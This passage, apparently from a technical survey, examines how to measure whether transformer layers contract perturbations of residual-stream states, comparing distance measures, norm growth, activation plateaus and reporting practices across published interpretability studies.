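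*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) uses a purely radial displacement, multiplying one token's initial state by 1 − ε. In a pre-norm model, the first block receives the same normalized input as in the unperturbed run and adds the same vector, but the sum has a different direction. For example, adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives a state at 45 degrees to the first axis, while adding it to (0.5, 0) gives one at 63 degrees. The raw distance between the two states is 0.5 before and after the addition, so a radial displacement can become an angular one without growing.

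The last choice is where to measure the distance. Measuring at the next layer shows one layer's response, while measuring at the end shows the combined response of all later layers. A displacement that grows tenfold and then shrinks to its original size gives the same distance at the end as one whose size never changed, so measuring at every layer is safer.

### Early and late injection

If the layers truly contract, an early displacement should affect the endpoint less than a late one, because it passes through more contracting layers. Whether experimenters can detect this difference depends on how they set the size of the displacement.

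Suppose a small tangential displacement of length δ enters after layer ℓ of a network with L layers. Each later layer multiplies its length by a, and the norm of the state grows by a factor of g per layer to a final value R. If the displacement stays tangential, the angle between the two endpoints is approximately

final angle ≈ δ · a^(L−ℓ)/R

R is the same for every injection layer. With a fixed δ, the trend therefore depends only on whether a is above or below one, which is a test of raw contraction. If δ is instead a fraction η of the norm at the injection layer, the formula becomes

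final angle ≈ η · (a/g)^(L−ℓ)

and the trend depends on whether a is above or below g, which is a test of relative contraction. The table gives final angles for a 40-layer network whose norm starts at 100 and grows 4.5 percent per layer. The displacement has a length of 10 or 10 percent of the norm.

| Raw factor a per layer | Length 10, injected at layer 0 / 20 / 40 | 10 percent of the norm, injected at layer 0 / 20 / 40 |
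|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.4° / 0.7° / 1.0° | 0.4° / 1.6° / 5.7° |
| 1.00 | 1.0° / 1.0° / 1.0° | 1.0° / 2.4° / 5.7° |
| 1.02 | 2.2° / 1.5° / 1.0° | 2.2° / 3.5° / 5.7° |
| 1.045 | 5.7° / 2.4° / 1.0° | 5.7° / 5.7° / 5.7° |

In the second row, the blocks do not respond to the displacement, and the residual stream carries it unchanged. The proportional test still shows early displacements shrinking from 5.7 degrees to 1.0, which a researcher could mistake for correction. In the last row, the layers preserve angles exactly, so there is no angular contraction. The fixed-length test still shows lower sensitivity when the displacement is injected later, because later states are longer and the same displacement turns them less.

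Real layers don't have a single factor a. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) leaves the net effect of many layers on a perturbation in trained networks as an empirical question.

### Displaced tokens in DINOv2

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, the DINOv2 study discussed earlier, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested for attraction in the Giant version of this image model, averaging over 10,000 ImageNet images. The model has patch tokens for small squares of the image, a class token that gathers information about the whole image, and four register tokens that correspond to no part of it. Because the norms of all three token types grow with depth, Jacobs and colleagues rejected Euclidean convergence and studied directions instead.

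The S-shaped curves of cosine similarity to the endpoint differ by token type. Registers approach their final directions first, then patches, and the class token last, after turning sharply in the late layers. In a low-dimensional projection, trajectories for images from five classes enter compact regions that differ by class, which Jacobs and colleagues interpret as angular attractors. Like the cosine curves, these regions provide little evidence about whether a displaced trajectory would return.

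They also found that late updates concentrate in about six dimensions, which they describe as consistent with convergence to low-dimensional attractors. But updates along a few directions can still push states apart along those directions.

The displacement test is more informative. Jacobs and colleagues add εu to a state, where u has independent standard normal coordinates, so the displacement is about ε√d long at every layer. The average displaced path bends back toward the original. This is some evidence of self-correction, but an average path is harder to interpret than an average distance. Displacements in different random directions partly cancel when averaged, so the average path can lie close to the original even if the individual paths do not.

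To compare injection layers, they divide the cosine distance between the displaced and original endpoints by ε. The text and the figure caption disagree about the result. According to the text, the sensitivity of patch tokens falls approximately log-linearly "with deeper injection", so late displacements have less effect. According to the caption, it falls "with remaining depth", so early displacements have less effect. The text's version is probably intended, because it contrasts patch tokens with the class token, whose sensitivity rises with later injection.

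Contraction predicts only the caption's version. With displacements of fixed length, that version would mean that a is below one and that displaced trajectories converge in Euclidean distance too. Jacobs and colleagues say norm growth rules out this Euclidean convergence.

In the text's version, raw displacements grow toward the endpoint. This growth is compatible with angular contraction if it is slower than the norm's, as in the third row of the table, but it isn't evidence of contraction. Jacobs and colleagues interpret the falling sensitivity as attenuation on the sphere, but a fixed displacement and a steadily growing norm would produce the same log-linear fall without any attenuation, as in the last row.

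The class token's trend looks more like contraction, since an early displacement has less effect than a late one. The token's sharp late turn may partly overwrite the effect of an earlier displacement. Jacobs and colleagues instead attribute the late rise in effect to the class token consolidating information from the whole image near the end. The formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because it treats each token separately and DINOv2's tokens exchange information at every layer.

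Cosine distance divided by ε also depends on the size of the displacement. For a small angle t, the cosine distance is about t²/2, and t is proportional to ε, so the divided value is still proportional to ε. Dividing by ε², or measuring the angle and dividing it by ε, would correct this. The error doesn't affect the trend across layers if ε stays the same, but values for different ε aren't comparable.

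Part of the regularity in DINOv2 may come from the architecture. In a separate test, Jacobs and colleagues found that a few repeated blocks could reproduce the states of untrained vision transformers even better than those of trained ones. Running the displacement test on an untrained network would show whether its paths also bend back.

### Teleported states in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts used much larger displacements, moving states to points on a grid, typically 10 by 10. They calculated the grid's plane from the last token's state before every attention and MLP block for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," they replaced the state at a chosen layer with each grid point and followed it for up to 12 blocks.

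Fernando and Guitchounts give different accounts of where the states recover. The results section of their 2025 preprint reports the best recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23, highly variable paths at layer 0, and the worst outcome at layer 31, but the abstract and discussion place the attractor-like behavior in the lower layers. In a later conference abstract, they report a pull toward the original states at layers 0 and 7 and flows toward other places at later layers, a result they call preliminary. Layer 7 is the only layer that shows recovery in both the preprint's results section and the conference abstract.

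The poor recovery at layer 31 is easy to explain without attractors. Layer 31 is the last layer, so only two blocks remain in which the state could return.

Each replacement state is the average state plus a point in the two-dimensional plane, so it lacks all prompt-specific information in the other 4,094 dimensions. Distance within the plane doesn't show whether the model restores any of it. Fernando and Guitchounts also calculated the plane from raw states at all depths, where the large-norm late states contribute most of the variation, so its main direction may largely follow norm growth. A grid that covers the late states would move an early state by many times its norm, but a late state by much less.

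The arrows showing the direction of movement on the grid also need a baseline. If the blocks wrote the same vectors regardless of the displacement, all arrows would be parallel and equally long, and those on one side of the original path would point toward it. An attractor requires arrows that point inward from every side.

### Stable regions and activation plateaus

Other researchers have measured how far they can move an early state before the model's output changes much. A range of displacements with little effect is called an activation plateau. It resembles a basin of attraction because many starting states lead to nearly the same endpoint.

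Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, displaced the last token's state near the start of GPT-2 small, either in a straight line or by rotation at constant norm. They compared predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and states in late layers by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. When they rotated real states toward random directions, the predictions barely changed until about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial states drawn from a normal distribution, the predictions showed no such plateau. This suggests that the robustness depends on the starting state, not just on the norm growth common to all states.

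Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and moved the state after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's state, A, to another's, B. They measured the raw distance between the moved state's endpoint and A's endpoint, then divided it by the distance between the endpoints of A and B. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the median curve was flat near both ends and rose steeply between them. The rise was sharper in larger models and later in training.

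In untrained models, the curves were almost straight, so the architecture alone doesn't create the plateaus. This control also limits how much of the plateaus could come from the straight-line path, which turns the state faster in the middle than at the ends. Janiak and colleagues argue that such paths stay close to a sphere because the space has many dimensions, but the midpoint between two perpendicular states of equal norm has only 71 percent of that norm.

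A plateau in relative distance can appear without raw contraction. Suppose states A and B start 10 apart and end 200 apart, and a third state starts 2 from A and ends 6 from A's endpoint. Its distance from A falls from 20 percent of the distance between A and B to 3 percent, which places it on a plateau in the graph, although its raw displacement has tripled. Norm growth that stretches all distances equally can't create the plateau, because both distances come from the same layer and their common growth cancels out. But the curve also doesn't show the absolute size of the displacement.

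Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, investigated the mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They moved the direction along an arc and changed the norm gradually, so that it would not become unusually small. For a state x, they measured

‖x − A‖/(‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where A and B are now the two undisturbed states at the layer of measurement. Each further layer between the injection and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary, with a somewhat stronger effect in early layers.

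They then replaced the output of every MLP block with its average over all steps of the path, so that the MLPs could not respond to the displacement. The plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. The plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. These results are good evidence that MLP computation creates the plateaus and that normalization isn't necessary for them. But the version without LayerNorm was originally trained with it, so its weights may have learned to compensate.

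Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended the work to six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had mentioned Gemma as an exception to their results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the radial part of the direction, rotated the last token's state at layer 2 while keeping its norm constant, and measured raw distance at the second-to-last layer. The main pattern also held for cosine distance and KL divergence.

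They compared directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions. If s is the sine of the rotation angle at which the response crosses a threshold, their model of a mixture is

(s cos φ/s₁)^p + (s sin φ/s₂)^p = 1

where φ sets the proportions, and s₁ and s₂ are the values of s for the two directions alone. If p is 2, the model gives neither direction special treatment. If p is larger, a mixture needs a larger rotation than the pure directions do. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and about 2.0 for random ones.

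The difference is small in practice. If two directions are equally sensitive and p is 2.3, s must be only about 5 percent larger for an equal mixture of them. But dilution by norm growth can't explain the difference, because it shrinks all tangential directions alike. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model corrects errors while preserving meaningful features. They also consider two alternatives, that plateaus reflect broad basins of attraction or that the model returns unusual states to the region where real states lie.

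### Separating correction from dilution

The most direct comparison is with a skip-only baseline, which requires no additional run of the model. The researcher adds the initial displacement δ, unchanged, to the original state at each later layer and calculates the angle between the original state and the sum. This is the angle that dilution alone would produce. Later blocks have reduced the displacement if the measured angle is smaller than this, and amplified it if the angle is larger. Freezing the MLP outputs, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did, comes close to this baseline but still lets the attention blocks respond.

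In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers injected a vector v into a language model's residual stream and found that the cosine similarity between the altered and original states returned toward one. They concluded that the network actively attenuates perturbations. Dilution from norm growth could explain the cosine result by itself, but they also found that the raw difference between the states, projected onto v, decayed exponentially. A displacement carried unchanged would keep its full projection.

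The second measurement is good evidence that later blocks write against v. It doesn't show that the whole displacement shrinks, because blocks can also add a component perpendicular to v. If a displacement of length 1 along v becomes 0.2 along v and 1.5 in a perpendicular direction, its projection onto v falls by 80 percent while its total length grows by about half. Reporting the full raw distance at each layer would show whether the whole displacement shrinks.

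Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the state makes the state 12 percent longer, so later writes of the same size turn it less. A norm-matched displacement avoids this initial difference in length by rotating the state at constant norm. The perturbed and unperturbed copies both still grow afterward, so dilution remains.

A control with untrained weights measures how much recovery the architecture produces without learning. But under the square-root law of untrained networks, most of the norm growth happens in the early layers. If each of 40 layers adds an orthogonal write as long as the initial state, the norm grows by a factor of 1.4 from layer 20 to the end, compared with 2.4 if it grows by a steady 4.5 percent per layer. The control may therefore underestimate the dilution of late displacements in a trained model, unless the researcher calculates a skip-only baseline for both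 models.

A perturbed trajectory may settle without returning to its original path. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) injects noise into the Ouro models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. With strong noise in Ouro-1.4B, the states at iterations 3 to 6 remained very similar to one another, much as they were without noise. The similarity index (0.93 to 0.98) ignores overall scale, so norm growth can't explain the result. But attention stayed more widely spread than in the undisturbed run, with an entropy of 2.9 to 3.1 instead of 2.26. The loop seems to have settled into a different state, which only a comparison with the undisturbed run could reveal.

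## Choosing a distance so that results can be compared

If a model returns a displaced state to its original path, the distance to that path shrinks under any reasonable definition of distance. Most published results on contraction are less clear-cut, and some could switch between contraction and expansion under a different distance. No single distance suits every claim, because some claims are about the residual-stream state, some about the copy that the next block receives, and some about the model's prediction.

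Two simple tests show the differences. In the first, every state doubles in length from one layer to the next. In the second, every state gains the same large vector.

### Seven distances compared

Let a and b be two states at the same layer of a residual stream of width d, and let t be the angle between them. Let S be the average pairwise distance between the states of many unrelated inputs at that layer, and let C be the covariance matrix of those states. Let γ be the layer's gain, and let p and q be the next-token distributions for a and b.

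The last two columns give the later distance divided by the earlier one. In the second test, a and b are perpendicular states of norm 10, and the shared vector has norm 100 and is perpendicular to both.

| Distance | Formula | What it leaves out | Every state doubled | Shared vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | ‖a − b‖ | How large the difference is compared with the states | 2 | 1 |
| Relative to the norm | ‖a − b‖/R, with R the mean of the two norms | Growth common to the states and their difference | 1 | 0.10 |
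| Relative to the spread of unrelated states | ‖a − b‖/S | Contraction or expansion common to all inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Angular | t, or 1 − cos t | Differences in length | 1 | 0.09 for t, 0.01 for 1 − cos t |
| Normalized with the layer's gain | √d · ‖γ ⊙ (a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖)‖ | Differences in length | 1 | 0.10 |
| Whitened | √((a − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − b)) | Any invertible linear change common to all inputs | 1 | 1 |
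| Output divergence, decoding the states directly | Sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary | Differences that do not affect the prediction | 1 | Close to 0 for a large enough vector |

A ratio of 1 isn't always the better result. Once every state contains the large shared vector, the next block receives nearly identical inputs, and the fall in angular distance correctly reflects this. The raw distance stays the same because no block has reduced the difference between the states.

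The spread-relative and whitened distances stay the same in both tests, but they can't detect contraction that affects all inputs equally. If every difference between states halved, S would halve, C would fall to a quarter, and both distances would be unchanged.

Whitening hides even more. If a layer multiplies every state by the same invertible matrix M, the difference between states a and b becomes M(a − b) and the covariance becomes MCMᵀ, so M cancels out of the formula. In the earlier linear example with growth factors of 1.10 and 1.02, the whitened distance between the two states would stay constant, although their directions converge.

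Another option is to subtract the layer's average state from a and b before calculating the angle. Neither test changes this centered angle, because the average doubles or gains the shared vector along with the states. However, no block receives a state centered this way. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of one state's coordinates, not the average of many states.

### Why angular distance needs a baseline

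Because of anisotropy, a small angle between two texts means little until we know the usual angle between unrelated texts at the same layer.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gave an early demonstration, using the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, of why cosine similarity needs a baseline. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of the same word is very high if the average between random words is zero, but if that average is 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

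Ethayarajh estimated the average similarity between random words at each layer, using a sample of 1,000 words, and subtracted it from the measured similarity. After this correction, words in the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more similar than random words. Without it, their high similarity in the late layers could have looked like convergence within a sentence.

Subtracting the baseline, however, limits an adjusted similarity to at most one minus the baseline, so it must be close to zero or negative when the baseline is almost 1. This limit contributes to Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer represents words in an almost maximally context-specific way. Dividing cosine distances instead avoids the problem.

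| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the pair | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Average similarity of unrelated states | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pair's similarity minus the average | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Pair's cosine distance divided by the average distance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pair's cosine distance shrinks 40-fold, but its adjusted similarity falls, as if the two states had become less alike. The ratio correctly shows that, at both layers, the pair is half as far apart as unrelated states.

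A high baseline may come from only a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel made this point in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) and called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Their extreme values depended heavily on the token's position or type, particularly for the first token and for periods, which are also typical attention sinks. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and the bidirectional model RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99. Between other tokens, it was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

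The value for GPT-2's other tokens is close to Ethayarajh's 0.6, so first tokens alone can't explain the anisotropy. A single large coordinate could still be responsible. In a state with 768 coordinates, one that is 34 times as large as each of the others holds 60 percent of the squared norm. If two such states share that coordinate and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine similarity is 0.6. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the similarity without the few largest coordinates.

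Newer models are anisotropic too. Mudarisov and colleagues found that states from different passages had positive average cosine similarity in all six models they studied, even though their comparison left out sinks at the start of a passage.

One shared direction doesn't fully describe this anisotropy. Modeling the endpoints of Qwen2.5-7B as a cloud around a single direction gave predictions of the share of competing endpoints that were off by a factor of about 4.4 on average. Letting the amount of variation differ across many directions reduced the factor to about 1.4. In Llama-3-8B, the single-direction model did slightly worse than assuming evenly spread directions. A baseline should therefore include the distribution of distances between unrelated states as well as their average, so that readers can tell how unusual a given pair is.

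### Whitening with too few samples

Whitening rescales every direction by its typical variation, which prevents a few dominant coordinates from determining the result. It requires many samples, because n states vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions. The 1,024 passages that Mudarisov and colleagues ran through each model would leave at least 3,073 directions without measured variance in a model of width 4,096, so the covariance matrix C would have no inverse C⁻¹.

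A common substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores the directions without variance. This can make the result meaningless. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n states after subtracting their average, so that C = XᵀX/(n − 1). If n is at most d + 1 and no state is an exact combination of the others, the matrix of inner products between the whitened states is

X C⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1)(I − **11**ᵀ/n)

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse and **1** is the vector of ones. The squared distance between any two of the states is therefore 2(n − 1), whatever the data. With 1,024 states, every pair is 45.2 apart at every layer, and no pair can ever contract.

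More samples reduce the problem slowly. By random-matrix theory, if the true variance is the same in all directions, the estimated variances will range approximately from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² times the true value, where d is the width and n is the number of independent states. For d = 4,096 and n = 16,384, this range is 0.25 to 2.25, so whitened lengths can differ threefold between equivalent directions. Reducing this difference to 22 percent takes about 410,000 independent states, and tokens from the same text are not independent.

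A researcher with fewer samples can estimate separate variances for just the leading directions and assign the rest a common variance. Mudarisov and colleagues used this approximation to model endpoint directions, not to whiten states. They chose the number of leading directions by testing the fit on held-out documents. It ranged from 16 in Llama-3-8B to 512 in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest number they tried. A whitened distance could depend strongly on this number, because whitening gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance.

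Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is simpler. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed states, the typical error in each estimated standard deviation is only about 2 percent. This scaling keeps extreme coordinates from dominating the distance, but a direction spread over many coordinates can still dominate it.

### Distances between predictions

Output divergence measures differences in what users of a model see. It is usually measured with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose formula is in the table. For small differences, KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the change in the token scores, with each token weighted by its probability. Halving a small difference therefore divides the divergence by about four, as with cosine distance.

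One way to obtain predictions from an intermediate state is the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and output head directly, as if the state were the final one. This method assumes that the intermediate layers represent information in the same form as the last layer. If they don't, the divergence can change because the decoder fits some layers better than others.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 27B, a 46-layer model. For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell averaged the model's states over 1,200 stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. Hollowell then used the logit lens to rank the 256,000 vocabulary items by how strongly each resulting vector promoted them. The median rank of the emotion's own word was about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23.

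Much of the arrangement of the emotion vectors existed earlier. Hollowell measured a cosine similarity of 0.960 between "afraid" and "scared" using only the input embeddings, before any layer had run, and 0.987 at layer 31. But the arrangement changed most sharply between layers 21 and 22, so the jump in readability isn't purely an artifact of the decoder. Still, someone relying on the decoder alone would get the impression that the emotions were barely distinguishable before layer 23.

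Hollowell also found that the final normalization suits whole states better than differences between them. Applying it removed "guilt" from the five tokens that the "guilty" vector promoted most at layer 31. Decoding each state separately and comparing the predictions is therefore a better way to compare two trajectories than decoding their difference. Trained decoders such as the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, reduce the mismatch between layers. But the translations can stretch or shrink differences by amounts that vary from layer to layer.

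The other way is to run the remaining layers, which needs no extra decoder. This measures how much displacing a state at a given layer changes the final prediction. It can't show two natural texts converging with depth, because an unaltered run gives the same final prediction whichever layer it is completed from. The result can also change if every state at an intermediate layer doubles in length, since what later layers add then changes the states' direction less.

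Distance between endpoints is only a moderate guide to divergence between predictions. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the correlation between cosine distance and KL divergence ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a linear relationship would account for 6 to 40 percent of the variation in divergence.

They also ranked the possible next tokens for each passage by probability. For each token, they measured how far the passage's endpoint was from the endpoints of other passages for which that token was the top prediction. Less probable tokens tended to have more distant endpoints in all six models by cosine distance, but the trend was statistically significant in only four by raw distance. We would expect this difference if the final normalization discards length.

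Cosine distance can't match the predictions exactly, because it weights all coordinates equally and the final gain and output head don't. In Gemma 2 27B, the largest final gain is about 82, so a difference at that coordinate counts about 6,700 times as much in a squared distance as the same difference at a coordinate with a gain of one.

### The case for keeping the norm

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) argue that direction alone misses useful information. They studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. At each layer, they measured how far the state moved from one generated token to the next and tested whether the average movement distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

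Furuya and Tanimura evaluated the measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. Euclidean movement had a higher AUROC than the cosine version in 22 of the 25 pairings of five reasoning models with five question sets. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement.

The comparison is probably less one-sided than it looks. Their cosine measure is a similarity, so it falls as movement increases, and they seem to have scored it without reversing its sign. If so, an AUROC of 0.16 is as informative as one of 0.84. The last column of the table gives the corrected values for Qwen3-8B.

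| Questions | Euclidean movement | Cosine similarity, as published | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, other academic subjects | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

With the same correction throughout, Euclidean movement keeps a small advantage over cosine distance. It scores higher in 16 of the 25 cases, lower in 7, and ties in 2. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, Euclidean movement scores 0.70 and cosine distance scores 0.67.

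Norm growth could produce this advantage even if the norms of individual states carried no information. An average of raw movements over all layers gives the most weight to late layers, where states are longest, while an average of cosine distances doesn't. Dividing each layer's movement by the average norm at that layer would test this explanation.

Furuya and Tanimura's main score, StALT, has a similar problem. It gives more weight to layers where the state changes most from the previous layer, and a temperature setting controls how strongly. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.7771 at every temperature from nearly zero to 10, which suggests that one layer received almost all the weight for each token. With equal weights, the AUROC was 0.7248. Because StALT selects layers by raw change, norm growth may bias it toward late ones.

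The norm is still worth reporting because it determines how far each later write turns the state. Reporting it separately keeps it out of the distance.

### Where the state is read

For most decoder-only models, Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of hidden states in which only the last entry has passed through the final normalization. A plot of distances over the whole list therefore switches to a different distance measure at its last point. If RMSNorm without a gain reduces two endpoints from norm 400 to norm 64, this normalization alone shrinks the raw distance between them by 84 percent.

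A researcher can easily check whether the last entry is already normalized by applying the output head to it. It is if this reproduces the model's scores, and it isn't if the scores match only when the final normalization is applied first. Recording the output of the last layer directly gives the actual endpoint.

Ethayarajh used an early version of this library, so the same problem may affect the finding of almost perfect similarity in GPT-2's last layer. If the last entry was already normalized, the learned shift could have made the directions more similar, but it wouldn't explain the rise in similarity that began at layer 8.

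TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, lets researchers read the state before the final normalization. By default, it folds the normalization's gain into the output head and can also alter what the blocks write to the stream. Hollowell turned these options off so that the states would match those of the released model.

Even when states are read before the final normalization, their norm can behave differently in the last layers. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured an average norm of 940 after the first layer, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the end. The norm grew almost steadily, except for a drop from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43. If distance is divided by the norm, two states at a constant raw distance would appear to move apart by 16 percent in that layer.

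Hollowell attributes the drop in norm to the final normalization and treats the geometry from layer 42 onward as not comparable with layer 31. But the final normalization comes after the last layer, so it can't shorten a state at layer 43. A more likely cause is a layer output that partly opposes the state it is added to. The emotion vectors mostly kept the same nearest neighbors through layer 43, so the drop did not rearrange them much. Researchers who exclude the last layers because of such a drop should still report them separately, because a late change could be part of the model's computation.

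Numerical precision also matters more as the norm grows. At the end of Gemma 2 27B, whose width is 4,608, a typical coordinate is about 630 in size. The bfloat16 format, which Hollowell used, represents values of this size in steps of 4. Rounding can therefore erase a small displacement, which would look like perfect contraction. Repeating a few runs at higher precision would show whether this happened.

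### Models that normalize the stream itself

In nGPT, every state has length one, so raw and angular distance always agree on whether a pair has contracted.

Franke and colleagues' anGPT fixes the norm only approximately and has no normalization before its blocks or output head, so its token scores are proportional to the norm of the endpoint. Discarding the norm would therefore lose information that affects the prediction, unlike in an ordinary pre-norm model.

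The baseline change in distance, measured with blocks that ignore their input, also differs between designs. Such a block writes the same vector to both states, which leaves their raw distance unchanged in a pre-norm model. In anGPT, with a weight of α = 0.1 on the write, the same operation multiplies the distance by 0.9/√0.82, or about 0.994, a fall of 0.6 percent per block.

The equivalent pre-norm update has an orthogonal write one-ninth as long as the state. It doesn't change the raw distance but lengthens the state by 0.6 percent, so the relative distance falls by the same amount as in anGPT. Comparing raw distances would suggest that only anGPT contracts, while relative distances show that the two updates are equivalent. Relative or angular distance is therefore better for comparing these designs.

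Comparisons between models of different depths need the total change in angle as well as the rate per layer. For example, an angular rate of −0.02 per layer reduces an angle by 38 percent over 24 layers and by 80 percent over 80 layers.

### Matching the distance to the claim

The claims in the literature fall into a few types, which need different distances.

| Claim | Suitable distance |
|---|---|
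| Later blocks counteract a displacement | Raw, compared with a displacement that the stream carries unchanged |
| A difference becomes small compared with the state | Relative to the norm |
| The blocks receive more similar inputs | Angular, or normalized with the gain for one particular block |
| Related texts converge more than unrelated ones | Relative to the spread of unrelated states |
| The same holds when no few directions dominate | Whitened, with enough samples |
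| A displacement affects the prediction less | Output divergence after running the remaining layers |

None of these distances is enough to establish an attractor without a test of whether displaced states return.

### A reporting standard

Raw distance and norm growth together give the relative distance. They don't give the angle if the two states differ in length, so a researcher has to measure it separately. Sink tokens can dominate all three measurements. Anisotropy makes a comparison with unrelated texts necessary, and an untrained network is necessary because the architecture alone can align states, as Farid found in GPT-2. A study of contraction should therefore report:

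- the average logarithmic change per layer in raw distance, norm and angle, for the same states and the same range of layers, with the total changes
- the same values for sink tokens, separately from the others
- the same values for unrelated texts, matched by token position and, where possible, by the token itself
- the same values for an untrained copy of the network
- whether the states come from before or after the final normalization, and the numerical precision

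Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling documents rather than pairs of passages. The 1,024 passages that Mudarisov and colleagues used form more than 500,000 pairs but come from only 333 to 361 documents, so treating the pairs as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

The following values are invented, for paraphrases followed over 32 layers with sink tokens excluded.

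| | Logarithmic rate per layer | Final value divided by initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance between paraphrases | 0.010 | 1.38 |
| Norm | 0.045 | 4.22 |
| Angle between paraphrases | −0.035 | 0.33 |
| Angle between unrelated texts | −0.030 | 0.38 |
| Angle between paraphrases, untrained network | −0.020 | 0.53 |

Together, the five rows would support the claim that later blocks receive more similar inputs, but not that they pull paraphrases toward a common state. The raw distance between paraphrases grew by 38 percent, and unrelated texts converged almost as much as paraphrases did. The paraphrases' angle fell only 15 percent further than that of unrelated texts, and an untrained network would have nearly halved it. A paper that gave only the third row could report that paraphrases contract to a third of their initial distance, and readers would not see these other results.
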